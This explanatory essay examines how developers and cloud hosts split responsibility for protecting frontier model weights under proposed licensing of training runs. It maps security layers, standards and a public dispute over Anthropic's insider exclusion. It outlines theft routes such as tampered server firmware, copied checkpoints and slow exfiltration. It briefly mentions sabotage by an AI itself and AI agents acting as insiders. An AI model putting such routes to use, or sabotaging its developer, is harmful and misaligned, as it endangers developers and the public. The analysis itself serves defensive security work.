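# Dividing responsibility for model weight security between AI developers and cloud hosts in licensing

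## How frontier models are trained on rented computers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for months, and several of the leading companies rent at least some of those chips. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the company that owns or operates the computers is the host. When a developer rents, the model it wants to keep secret is in buildings it does not guard, on machines that another company's staff install and repair. Dividing responsibility for model weight security means deciding which company is responsible for each part of keeping the model secret. This becomes a formal question if a public authority licenses training runs, because the applicant would then have to vouch for safeguards it does not own.

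The renting is present practice. The licensing of training runs is, for now, a proposal.

### Weights, checkpoints and the value of a copy

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Training starts from largely random values and adjusts them over many steps to improve the model's output. Anyone who copies the trained weights can run the model. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that the run can resume after a fault.

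Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These figures are old, and developers' spending on computing has grown enormously since, so the gap between training and running costs has probably widened. A thief would also need computing power and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. RAND thought the architecture was harder to protect than the weights and could possibly be worked out from them.

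Theft also makes misuse harder to prevent. A developer that serves its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but these safeguards don't apply to a stolen copy, and nobody can recall one. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the best of their day, citing press accounts about Meta and the French company Mistral. Frontier weights run to terabytes, however, so copying them is easier to notice or slow down than the theft of an architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

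### From contract to final checkpoint

In a hypothetical case, a developer rents a cluster in one building for 90 days and trains a model with one trillion weights. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft prepared for the US standards agency NIST, is a good guide to the building's layout. It divides the computing environment into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management.

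The developer and the cloud host first agree on capacity, dates, location and price. No weights exist yet unless the developer plans to build on an earlier model, whose weights are stored on the developer's own systems or with another host. These negotiations still matter for security, because a developer that forgets to ask for inspection rights then will probably struggle to get them later.

The host then installs the machines, and its administrators configure the computers, storage and networks from the management zone. The developer receives accounts and brings in its software and training data through the access zone, typically using data transfer nodes, which are machines that move large files in and out quickly.

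During training, the weights are stored in fast memory packaged with each accelerator (the specialised chips used for training). A trillion weights do not fit on one chip, so the developer's software spreads them over many, and the chips constantly exchange updates over the high-speed network within and between racks. Both the memory and the network therefore carry secret data. A copy of the weights becomes more valuable as the run goes on, because the weights are close to noise on the first day and close to the finished product by the last week.

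Guo and Tomlinson describe machines at this scale failing daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine halting a run of several weeks. The developer therefore saves checkpoints often in the storage zone, on local disks, shared file systems and large object stores. At two bytes per weight, one trillion weights fill 2 terabytes. Hourly saves over 90 days would make 2,160 copies, about 4.3 petabytes, if the developer deleted none of them. The real files would be bigger because they also hold the training software's working values. A sensible developer deletes most checkpoints during the run, but somebody has to delete them properly from drives that belong to the host. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one route to theft.

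When training ends, the developer saves a final checkpoint and moves it out through the access zone to wherever the model will be tested, trained further or served to customers, which may well be another host's site. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of traffic through these gateways, which would slow the transfer of files this large. Old checkpoints stay in the rented building until someone wipes them.

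### Kinds of host and the ordinary split of duties

A hyperscaler is a very large general cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Meta as hyperscalers, though Meta mostly supplies itself. A bare-metal provider rents out whole machines without the virtualization software that lets several customers share one computer, and leaves most of the software to the customer. On a leased single-tenant site, the developer is the only customer in the building or on the campus, while a landlord or operator supplies the structure and power and often runs the site day to day. These categories overlap, since a hyperscaler can rent out bare-metal machines or dedicate a whole campus to one customer.

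Cloud companies typically divide security duties with their customers under the shared-responsibility model. Ordinarily, the provider secures the cloud itself and the customer secures what it puts there. The exact division depends on how much of the work the customer pays the provider to do.

| Service | What the provider secures | What the customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure: rented machines, storage and networks | Buildings, hardware, physical network, virtualization layer | Operating systems, software, data, user accounts |
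| Platform: a managed environment for the customer's own code | All of the above, plus operating systems and managed tools | Its code and data, and who may reach them |
| Software: a finished application | Nearly everything that runs | Its data, accounts and settings |

Frontier training belongs mostly in the infrastructure row. Heim and colleagues analyze only services that give customers real freedom in how they use the hardware, which include some platform services but exclude ready-made models. On bare metal, the host is responsible for less because there is no virtualization layer to manage. If the host also runs the storage or the job scheduler as a managed service, it is responsible for more of that part, so a single training contract can divide responsibility differently for different parts of the system.

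A control is a single safeguard, such as a locked cage, an access rule or a log, and many controls are partly the host's responsibility and partly the developer's. If a thief walks out of the building with a drive full of checkpoints, the host's physical security has failed, but the drive is useless if the developer encrypted the files and kept the keys elsewhere. Physical security doesn't help if the developer gives two hundred employees permission to download the same files. Heim and colleagues say more generally that the two companies' efforts complement each other and cannot replace each other. They also see an advantage in concentration, since several developers can benefit from one large provider's spending on security.

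The shared responsibility model is a commercial convention that cloud providers write for all kinds of customers. A reviewer, the official or appointed expert who decides whether an applicant's security plan is adequate, would need the division of responsibility specified for each layer.

### Who hosts the leading developers in late 2026

Anthropic rents computing from companies that compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's stock-market prospectus named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main cloud suppliers and disclosed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. *앤트로픽 "2045년까지 8천억 달러 규모 AI 인프라 계약"* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the same filing, adds contracts worth up to $86 billion with two newer cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.

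Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop their own models, and Amazon has its own AI products. Anthropic warned investors that its three big cloud suppliers might put their own computing needs first, and might "gain insight" into its business that could shape their competitive strategies. The warning concerns commercial information and does not seem to accuse the hosts of stealing weights. The three suppliers have also invested heavily in Anthropic and buy its products, so a theft would harm them too.

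The SpaceX contracts show how quickly an arrangement can change. A SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026) gives Anthropic capacity at COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and lets either side leave on 90 days' notice. By October, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the price was about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and neither party could give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March on the other. Either party could still have left both agreements by the end of May 2027. A frontier training run can take months, so an applicant could plausibly lose its host during the term of a licence.

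Anthropic is also moving towards leased sites, under the name Anthropic Direct. Forlini describes this as essentially standing up its own data centers, but Anthropic will be a tenant, and its partners will secure the land, power and facilities and continue to manage the buildings. The arrangement should make Anthropic less dependent on rivals, but it will depend just as much on other companies' guards and technicians.

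OpenAI's suppliers are just as varied. Microsoft is its largest supplier of computing and one of its investors, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Oracle said in November that it had secured the money to fulfil its infrastructure contract with OpenAI, ServerNews reported in *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). A machine-written Chinese brief from DoNews, *Oracle完成OpenAI合作所需租金筹集，Abilene园区已投入GPT-6训练*, places the training of GPT-6 Astra at the Abilene campus in Texas. This is thin evidence, though it fits Oracle's role. OpenAI has also leased a 10-gigawatt campus, Deutscher (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. TensorWave, a much smaller specialist, will supply 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips over six years, according to Dina (2026) in *TensorWave OpenAI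 deal*.

Contracts like these can cover serving customers as well as training, so a list of suppliers does not show where weights are created. A license application would have to name the actual training sites. Much of this does not apply to Google and Meta, since each can act as both developer and host. Heim and colleagues argue that such companies should not escape oversight by calling the work internal.

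### RAND's five security levels

Developers and policy writers often use a scale that RAND published in 2024 to describe how well a company protects its weights. Each successive level corresponds to a more capable attacker.

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort.
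- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the handful of most capable states.

RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it considered the minimum. The roughly thirty experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the best-resourced states. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in mid-2024 and described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A licence condition that just said "SL4" would therefore set a goal but leave much disagreement about how to meet it.

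The scale is also awkward to apply to rented computers because RAND wrote the measures for AI organisations to carry out themselves. At SL1, the entry for physical security is simply cloud providers' data centres. By SL3, somebody must sweep the premises for unauthorised devices, and SL4 may require changes to how data centres are set up. In a rented building, much of that work falls to the host. RAND also warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so a developer's excellent software controls cannot compensate for a host's poor physical security.

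### The present state of frontier licensing

If training runs were licensed, a developer could not start a run above a certain size until an authority approved it. Belfield (2024) gives the fullest description of such a proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He would first require developers to notify the government before a frontier run, then add a risk assessment, and eventually require pre-approval, as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. The developer would submit evidence of the model's expected capabilities and risks, plans for testing it, and details of the developer's information security. The requirement would depend on the amount of computation, because nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. The threshold under discussion at the time was 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

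No international body does this. Belfield's International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor national regimes, but it too is still a proposal.

The closest national arrangement to licensing in 2026 is probably the American one, which concerns the release of models. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework for frontier models and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and took them out of public use. OpenAI then held its GPT-5.6 model to a limited preview at the government's request, until officials cleared a broad launch in July. The think tank Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps are in effect a licence.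 It is a critic of the administration, but the events support much of its case. But by the time a government clears a release, the weights have already existed for some time, quite possibly in a cloud host's data centre.

President Biden's 2023 order came closer to covering the training stage. Heim and colleagues describe its plan to have American hosts identify foreign customers and report when those customers train highly capable models. The plan did not require approval for the training, and Trump has since repealed the order. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, but it also doesn't require a permit before training begins.

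## Working out who controls each layer

The cloud industry's shared-responsibility model is too coarse for a reviewer. For example, "physical security" covers guards, cameras, visitor logs, rack locks and the disposal of old drives, and three companies may each do some of that work in one building. A responsibility matrix is a table that assigns each control to the developer, the host or both. Companies already draw up such tables for ordinary cloud audits, but attaching one to an application to train a frontier model is still a proposal.

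To build one, the applicant lists every place where the weights will exist during the run, including accelerator memory, network links, disks and the machines that move files in and out. It then lists everything and everyone that could reach those places, sorts the list into layers, and names the company that operates each layer at each site. Asking which company could change a layer immediately without the other's permission is a better test than asking who owns it, since a developer may own the machines in a leased building while the landlord's technicians replace failed parts. Finally, the applicant lists the controls in each layer and writes down what each company has to do.

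### Common, hybrid and system-specific controls

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has terms that work fairly well for describing who controls each layer. A *common control* is one that one or more information systems inherit. Data centre guards are an example, because they protect every system in the building. A *system-specific control* serves a single system, such as the rule on which researchers can download checkpoints from a particular training run. A *hybrid control* is partly common and partly system-specific. Encrypted storage is often hybrid because the host supplies the encryption service, while the developer switches it on and decides who may use the keys.

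The protection can also come from another company. NIST uses the term *control inheritance* when outsiders develop, implement, assess, authorise and monitor all or part of a control. A developer that inherits a control may therefore have had no part in designing, running or checking it.

| NIST's term | Entry in the matrix | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Inherited | Host | Guards at the gate |
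| Hybrid | Shared | Host and developer, each with its own task | Encrypted checkpoint storage |
| System-specific | Developer-owned | Developer | Permission to download a checkpoint |

NIST's categories don't exactly match those in a licence matrix, because NIST sorts controls by system and the matrix sorts them by company. For example, a developer's background checks on its own employees protect all of its systems, so they are common controls under NIST's definition. In the matrix they are developer-owned, because no host is involved. An applicant that copies entries from an existing NIST security plan has to check which company is responsible for each "common" control.

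Applicants will probably also be tempted to label too many controls "inherited." A locked cage, for example, is a shared control even if the host guards it alone, because the developer still has to say who may enter and revoke access for people who have left the company.

### What current standards say about the division

Several organisations published standards or drafts on AI data centre security in 2026. These mostly don't offer a division of duties that an applicant could copy, because the more detailed documents are about a single organisation.

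Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out 43 controls in ten families for protection at the top of RAND's scale. Their version 0.1 is a preliminary draft, built as a supplement to SP 800-53, and it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and chips with particular security features. Both sides of the rental contract took part in the work: the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI lab decision-makers, data centre operators and chip providers among the participants. Even so, nearly every duty falls on "the organization", with no split between developer and host. (A reader searching the draft for "host" will find the word used for the main processor side of a server.)

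Thiergart and colleagues let either a chief security officer or a site security manager accredit the secure areas. On a rented site, those two people may work for different companies, and the host's manager could accredit the host's own building. The draft already lists private self-certification as an open question, and renting makes that question harder to resolve.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) deliberately addresses the single-organisation case. It compares widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a training site that has one owner and one tenant. Its main finding is that none of these standards was designed for AI training, so labs and operators must either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or improvise. The single-owner assumption suits a company such as Google training on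 its own machines, but it leaves out most of what a developer renting from someone else would have to settle. The technical gaps it identifies also exist on rented sites.

ETSI (2026), a European standards body, announced a security baseline in June for platforms that host model training and inference. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (ETSI, 2026), or TS 104 033, is written for people who design such platforms, and its requirements apply to "the platform". ETSI divides a platform into hardware, basic software such as the operating system, and a layer of machine-learning frameworks and management tools. On bare metal, the host typically supplies the hardware and the developer installs most of the rest, so neither company operates the whole platform. ETSI also prohibits remote access by accounts with root privilege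 (full administrative power), but bare-metal customers commonly run their machines through such accounts. A reviewer would therefore learn little from a claim of compliance with TS 104 033 unless the applicant said which company meets which clause.

In NIST's draft SP 800-239, published in July, Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" on shared computers. Tenants want to keep their applications and data private, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms, and operators want to protect the data centre from malicious code and hostile tenants. In a rented training run, the developer is both tenant and model owner, which leaves two parties, plus any other tenants on the same site. The operator's concern limits how much control a host will hand over, and few hosts would let a customer rewrite the firmware on machines they plan to rent to someone else later.

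Guo and Tomlinson leave out the site perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain and the personnel. A companion effort will cover these, though the draft does describe supply-chain and insider threats. A host controls most of the omitted parts, so for now the draft helps least where a renting developer has least influence. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), thinks the draft's security measures emphasise operators' obligations more than those of tenants or model owners. The firm also points out that earlier NIST publications ended up in federal procurement rules. If this one does too, an applicant could cite duties that its host already has.

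The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), comes closest to a ready-made division. It calls for exactly one accountable party for each component and distinguishes that party from those that do or support the work. It makes the cloud provider accountable for computing infrastructure, but also lists secure training infrastructure among the model provider's responsibilities. A rented training cluster fits both descriptions, and CoSAI's matrix doesn't resolve the overlap. For rented infrastructure, the matrix labels all five of its layers both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", although the framework defines "customer-owned" as full customer accountability with no default controls from the provider.

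The rule of one accountable party is still a good one if the applicant applies it to each task within a hybrid control, since the control as a whole has two parties by definition.

### Twelve layers of a rented training run

An applicant can therefore borrow the standards' controls but has to work out for itself how to divide responsibility for them. The entries below describe typical present practice, and individual contracts will differ. In the column for a leased site, the developer is assumed to bring and run its own machines. If the landlord supplies the machines, the arrangement is closer to bare metal.

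| Layer | Hyperscaler | Bare-metal provider | Leased single-tenant site | How an attacker there could reach the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site and guards | Host | Host, or the landlord it rents from | Landlord or site operator, sometimes with the developer's own guards | Carry out a drive, or attach a device to a machine or cable |
| Hardware supply | Host | Host | Developer | Plant a component before delivery that opens a way in later |
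| Firmware and baseboard management controllers | Host | Host, though a customer with full access may be able to alter firmware | Developer | Run hidden code beneath the operating system |
| Management plane | Host | Host for power and installation, developer for the software above | Developer; the operator keeps power and cooling | Reconfigure many machines at once and copy their disks |
| Virtualization | Host | Usually absent | Developer, if used | Break out of one customer's virtual machine into another's memory |
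| Accelerator network | Host | Usually host | Developer | Copy weights and updates as they pass between chips |
| Storage and checkpoints | Both | Developer for local disks, host for managed storage and old drives | Developer | Copy a checkpoint |
| Encryption keys | Both, or developer alone | Usually developer | Developer | Unlock checkpoints stolen elsewhere |
| Job scheduling | Developer, or host if managed | Developer, or host if managed | Developer | Submit a job that reads the weights and saves them somewhere else |
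| Training code | Developer | Developer | Developer | Hide instructions in a software library that the run loads |
| Staff accounts | Each company for its own staff | Each company for its own staff | Each company for its own staff | Steal or misuse an account that can read checkpoints |
| Outbound traffic | Both | Both | Developer, with a telecoms carrier | Send a copy out slowly among permitted transfers |

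**Site, hardware and firmware.** At SL5, Thiergart and colleagues would let only people with the organisation's highest clearance enter secure areas unescorted, and always in groups of at least two. Everyone else, including vendors, would need an escort. Machines in a large cluster fail daily, so the host's technicians would need to enter a rented site constantly. The developer would have to clear those technicians itself, accept the host's clearance, or supply many escorts. A matrix entry of only "guards: host" would not show which option the developer had chosen.

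A baseboard management controller is a separate processor on a server's motherboard. Administrators use it to monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely, and it works independently of the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson report several weaknesses in these controllers, including leaked credentials and insecure interfaces that give full remote access. An attacker who gained access to one could install altered firmware and restart the server. The attacker's code would then start before the operating system and already be running when the developer loaded the weights. It would remain even if someone reinstalled the operating system or replaced the hard drive.

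An earlier customer can carry out the same kind of attack. Guo and Tomlinson note that renting a bare-metal server can give an attacker the full access needed to tamper with its boot firmware. The host should therefore restore approved firmware between customers, and the developer should check the firmware before any weights arrive.

**Management plane and virtualization.** The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the management plane can spread across a whole cluster. It recommends treating the plane as a Tier-0 network, the most sensitive class, because whoever controls it can control the systems beneath. A developer that uses a hyperscaler inherits nearly all of this layer from it. This layer is probably the best choice for a reviewer who has time to examine only one inherited layer closely.

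On bare metal, no neighbour can break out of a virtual machine, but each customer has more direct access to the hardware, which makes firmware tampering easier. The right controls therefore depend on whether the developer rents bare metal or virtual machines.

Guo and Tomlinson describe another leak between customers. If nobody clears an accelerator's memory properly after a job, the next customer may be able to read what remains. After a training run, that could include pieces of the finished model. The developer can overwrite the memory before leaving, and the host can reset the chips before renting them out again. The matrix should name one company as accountable for confirming that the memory was cleared.

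**Accelerator network.** Ordinary data centres put firewalls and inspection devices at their edges and between internal networks. In a training cluster, most traffic moves between the chips at enormous volume, and the Foundation for American Innovation says these networks have no inspection points. Thiergart and colleagues propose that accelerators encrypt everything they send to one another. This depends on features that the chip's manufacturer has to build in, since neither the developer nor the host can add them after delivery. The matrix may need a column for the manufacturer for this control.

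Training across several buildings involves still more companies. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept traffic on the long links between sites. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each group of machines with direct access to the weights inside one facility, banning network connections between such groups, and using encrypted physical media for large transfers. They concede that this might make training across distant sites infeasible, and they have asked for evidence on whether long links can be secure enough.

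A checkpoint is the most convenient thing to steal because it is already a portable copy of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends protecting checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system and found that existing standards cover it poorly.

ETSI recommends ("should") that each tenant on a shared platform manage its own encryption keys, and requires ("shall") that tenants be barred from reading each other's content. A licence could also require tenants to manage their own keys. Even then, the machines need the decrypted weights during training, and a host with enough control over the machines might read them from memory. Confidential computing, which isolates data in use from the machine's operator, is meant to prevent this.

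The developer mostly controls the job, code and account layers under every kind of host, and a well-run data centre does little to protect them. In December 2022, attackers got a malicious package called torchtriton into the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. A library like that runs with the training job's permissions, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the host's systems. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and cryptographically signed code near the weights and would ban interactive programming there, which many researchers would find a painful change.

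Both companies have staff accounts to manage, and some accounts now belong to AI agents. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents among potential insiders because the agents act autonomously. If a developer lists its engineers but not the agents that launch and repair its training jobs, it omits accounts that may have very broad access.

**Outbound traffic.** Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that theft takes too long even if nobody notices it. They don't specify the exact limit. Copying all one trillion weights of the hypothetical model, which fill 2 terabytes, would take about 93 days at 2 megabits per second, but less than four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second. The approach depends on the model being much larger than anything that legitimately needs to leave.

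At a rented site, this becomes a shared control. The host would normally install and guard the limiting device. The developer should propose the limit because it knows how large the model is and how much output it needs. The finished model also has to leave the site eventually, which requires an exception that both companies approve.

### Turning layers into tasks

A layer marked "both" tells a reviewer little. The entries become useful once the applicant breaks each control into tasks, as in this invented extract for a developer training on bare metal:

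| Control | Type | Host's task | Developer's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting of guards | Inherited | Vet guards before they start and repeat the checks | None in daily operation |
| Access to the cage | Shared | Check identities and record every entry | Keep the list of permitted people up to date and read the entry log |
| Clean firmware | Shared | Restore approved firmware before handing over a machine | Check it before loading weights |
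| Failed drives | Shared | Destroy each drive and report its serial number | Encrypt the drives from the first day and compare serial numbers with the inventory |
| Checkpoint downloads | Developer-owned | None | Require two people to approve each download |

The task of destroying failed drives shows why the detail matters. A host could destroy every drive it receives and not notice that one went missing on the way to the shredder. The developer would notice only if it kept an inventory and someone compared it with the host's list of destroyed drives.

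Each of the host's tasks also needs a matching clause in the contract. SP 800-53 already requires buyers to include the "allocation of responsibility" for security in the contract when they acquire a system or service, and Thiergart and colleagues build on that control. They also keep NIST's requirement that the main contractor's controls appear in its subcontractors' contracts. In a data centre, those subcontractors could include the guard company, the maintenance firm and whoever collects the old drives. If the host promises the developer a control that the guard company has no contractual duty to provide, the matrix will look complete but the control may not exist.

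### Combining the risks

Most large developers use more than one host, so their weights may be at risk in several places. A simple calculation shows how those risks combine, using invented figures because nobody has published reliable annual theft rates for frontier weights.

Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of getting the weights through the developer's own systems and staff, 3% through host A and 5% through host B. The chance of a year without a theft is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 90.3%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 9.7%.

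| Change | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 9.7% |
| Developer halves its own risk to 1% | 8.8% |
| Host A halves its risk to 1.5% | 8.3% |
| Host B halves its risk to 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Host B holds the weights for only 90 days | 6.1% |

Halving the developer's share of the risk cuts the total by less than one percentage point. Even a developer with perfect security would face a risk of about 7.9% from its two hosts. The biggest improvement in this example comes from wiping host B's copies promptly after a 90-day run, assuming that host B's 5% risk is spread evenly over the year. But the risk probably grows towards the end of a run, as the weights become more valuable, so the improvement could be smaller.

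The multiplication assumes that a theft through one company doesn't change the chance of a theft through another. That is doubtful, because both hosts may buy servers from the same manufacturer and one spy agency may be attacking all three companies. If the three separate figures are right, the total must be between 5% and 10%. It would be 5% if thefts through the other two companies happened only in years when there was also a theft through host B, and 10% if thefts through different companies never happened in the same year.

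Dependence between risks also changes which repairs are worth making. Suppose 2 percentage points of each host's risk come from a flaw in firmware that both use, and an attacker who exploits it steals the weights from both. The total risk of theft is then about 7.9%, because some of the thefts coincide. Fixing the flaw would cut the total to about 6.0%, roughly twice the benefit of halving the developer's own risk. Separate assessments of the two hosts could easily miss this benefit, since neither would show that the other host had the same flaw.

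Attackers can also adapt. If the developer halves its own risk and they respond by trying harder at host B, raising the risk there from 5% to 6%, the total goes back to about 9.7%, and the developer's spending will have barely reduced it.

Dependence is more dangerous where an attacker must get past two barriers. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals an encrypted checkpoint and a 2% chance that someone steals its key. If the thefts are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 0.1%. If whoever gets the key can always get the checkpoint too, the chance is 2%, twenty times as high. This could happen if one administrator can reach both the storage and the key service. An applicant that counts encryption as a second barrier should show that no single person or account has access to both.

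## Deciding whether the host's own staff count as a threat

A responsibility matrix records what the host has agreed to do, but not whether the weights would stay secret if the host's own staff tried to steal them. Technicians handle the machines, administrators run the management plane, and executives can give orders to both. A security plan has to specify which of them it protects against. In November 2025 a public dispute over Anthropic's security policy showed how easily a developer can leave this unclear. The dispute concerned one company's voluntary promise, not a licence, but a licensing body would face the same problem.

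### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. In 2025 the policy tied safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's SL scale. ASL-3 applied, among other cases, to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. For such models, Anthropic said it would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". If it could not show this, it would restrict deployment and further scaling.

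Version 2.2 of the policy, in force during the dispute, specified which attackers the standard did and did not cover. It also had a clause on "third-party environments", meaning partners' computers.

| Wording in version 2.2 | Status | Could it describe a host's staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate espionage teams | In scope | Yes, since the hosts are corporations |
| Internal employees | In scope, with the exception below | Only if "internal" extends beyond Anthropic |
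| "Sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access | Out of scope | Yes, if a host's staff can be insiders |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, able to build new attacks on unknown software flaws | Out of scope | Possibly, for the largest hosts |
| Third-party environments | Anthropic must document how its models meet the standard there | It covers the place but does not classify the people |

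On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, a much larger group. Anthropic (2026) describes this on its policy page as "a minor revision". The company activated the ASL-3 standard for the first time later in May 2025.

Anthropic gave two reasons in its changelog. First, it said the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak (a way around the model's refusals) was more likely to cause than a theft. Second, the other danger that triggered ASL-3 was AI that could automate junior research work, and Anthropic's main worry there was sabotage by the AI itself. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

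Outsiders could not check how small that number was, and tighter access rules would not necessarily reduce it. In 2024 Anthropic had published plans to replace lasting access to the weights with temporary, approved access. But the new definition also excluded anyone who could *request* temporary access, so an engineer who moved from lasting to temporary access would have stayed outside the standard.

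### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka runs the online forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), he argued roughly as follows:

1. A developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that supply its computers.
2. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at its own hosts.
3. Claude, Anthropic's model, is available in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer it too. The weights are therefore probably in many ordinary data centres.
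4. If a senior executive at one of these companies backed a theft, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access. It could alter the entry logs, for example, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.
5. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.
6. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

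He did not think the underlying choice was especially reckless. He objected that the written promise did not match what the company was doing.

The same argument applies to models in training as to models that customers already use, because the weights are on the host's machines in both cases, although a training run typically uses far fewer sites.

### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including cloud ones, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May update dealt with the concern because the update had excluded sophisticated insiders.

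Holden Karnofsky, another member of Anthropic's staff, also said at first that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. His concern at this level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. He cited the American cybersecurity agency CISA to support defining "insider" broadly, by access rather than by employer.

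Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic. He thought the broad meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he didn't think thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and that fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it would meet the definition.

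Habryka argued that authorisation was irrelevant because thieves do things they aren't authorised to do. He added that the policy's definition referred to access to *systems that process* weights, which a data centre manager plainly has. Karnofsky then conceded that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he did not know why the definition was worded that way.

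That concession changed the argument, because if only people with authorised access to the weights are sophisticated insiders, a host's technician with physical access to the machines but no permission to see the weights is back in scope. Karnofsky accepted this. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he said he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought such protection unlikely, and the discussion largely ended there.

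### Which steps hold

The claim that weights are no safer than the host is nearly right. It holds wherever the host's machines process weights in a form the host could read. Hardware that keeps the host out would make the weights' safety depend less on the host's, so the claim depends on how good that hardware is.

Habryka's reading of the promise has good support in the text. Anthropic attached the footnote defining insiders to the words "internal employees", and in its changelog it justified the exclusion on the grounds that few *employees* could steal a model. Neither the footnote's placement nor this justification makes much sense if the excluded group includes other companies' staff. Karnofsky's broad meaning is reasonable in security work, where contractors and repair staff often count as insiders, but it fits this document badly.

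I think Habryka dismissed the exclusion for about ten very capable groups too quickly. He argued that a host could steal the weights without using unknown software flaws, and that a list including Amazon and Google could hardly be limited to ten. But Anthropic defined these groups by their capabilities, not by how they would carry out a given theft, and Google has the money and researchers to find such flaws. The stated reason for the exclusion, that the model would add little to these groups' ability to do harm, also applies to a company with its own frontier models. Karnofsky did not rely on the exclusion, but it gave Anthropic a better textual defence than the insider footnote did.

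The location of the weights is not seriously in doubt, but the two steps about physical access and extraction are much harder to judge from outside. One commenter pointed out that Amazon had designed its servers to give its own staff no access to customers' data, and that an outside security firm had examined the design. Habryka replied that people with unlimited time at a machine have often defeated such protections. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic recommended stronger protections for data centres, and inferred that Anthropic's hosts did not yet have them all. The recommendation makes this plausible but falls far short of proving it.

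So Habryka showed that the promise was ambiguous, but not that Anthropic had broken it. Nobody could have publicly settled whether it had, because the evidence was in contracts and security plans that Clinton could not discuss. A licensing reviewer could demand those documents.

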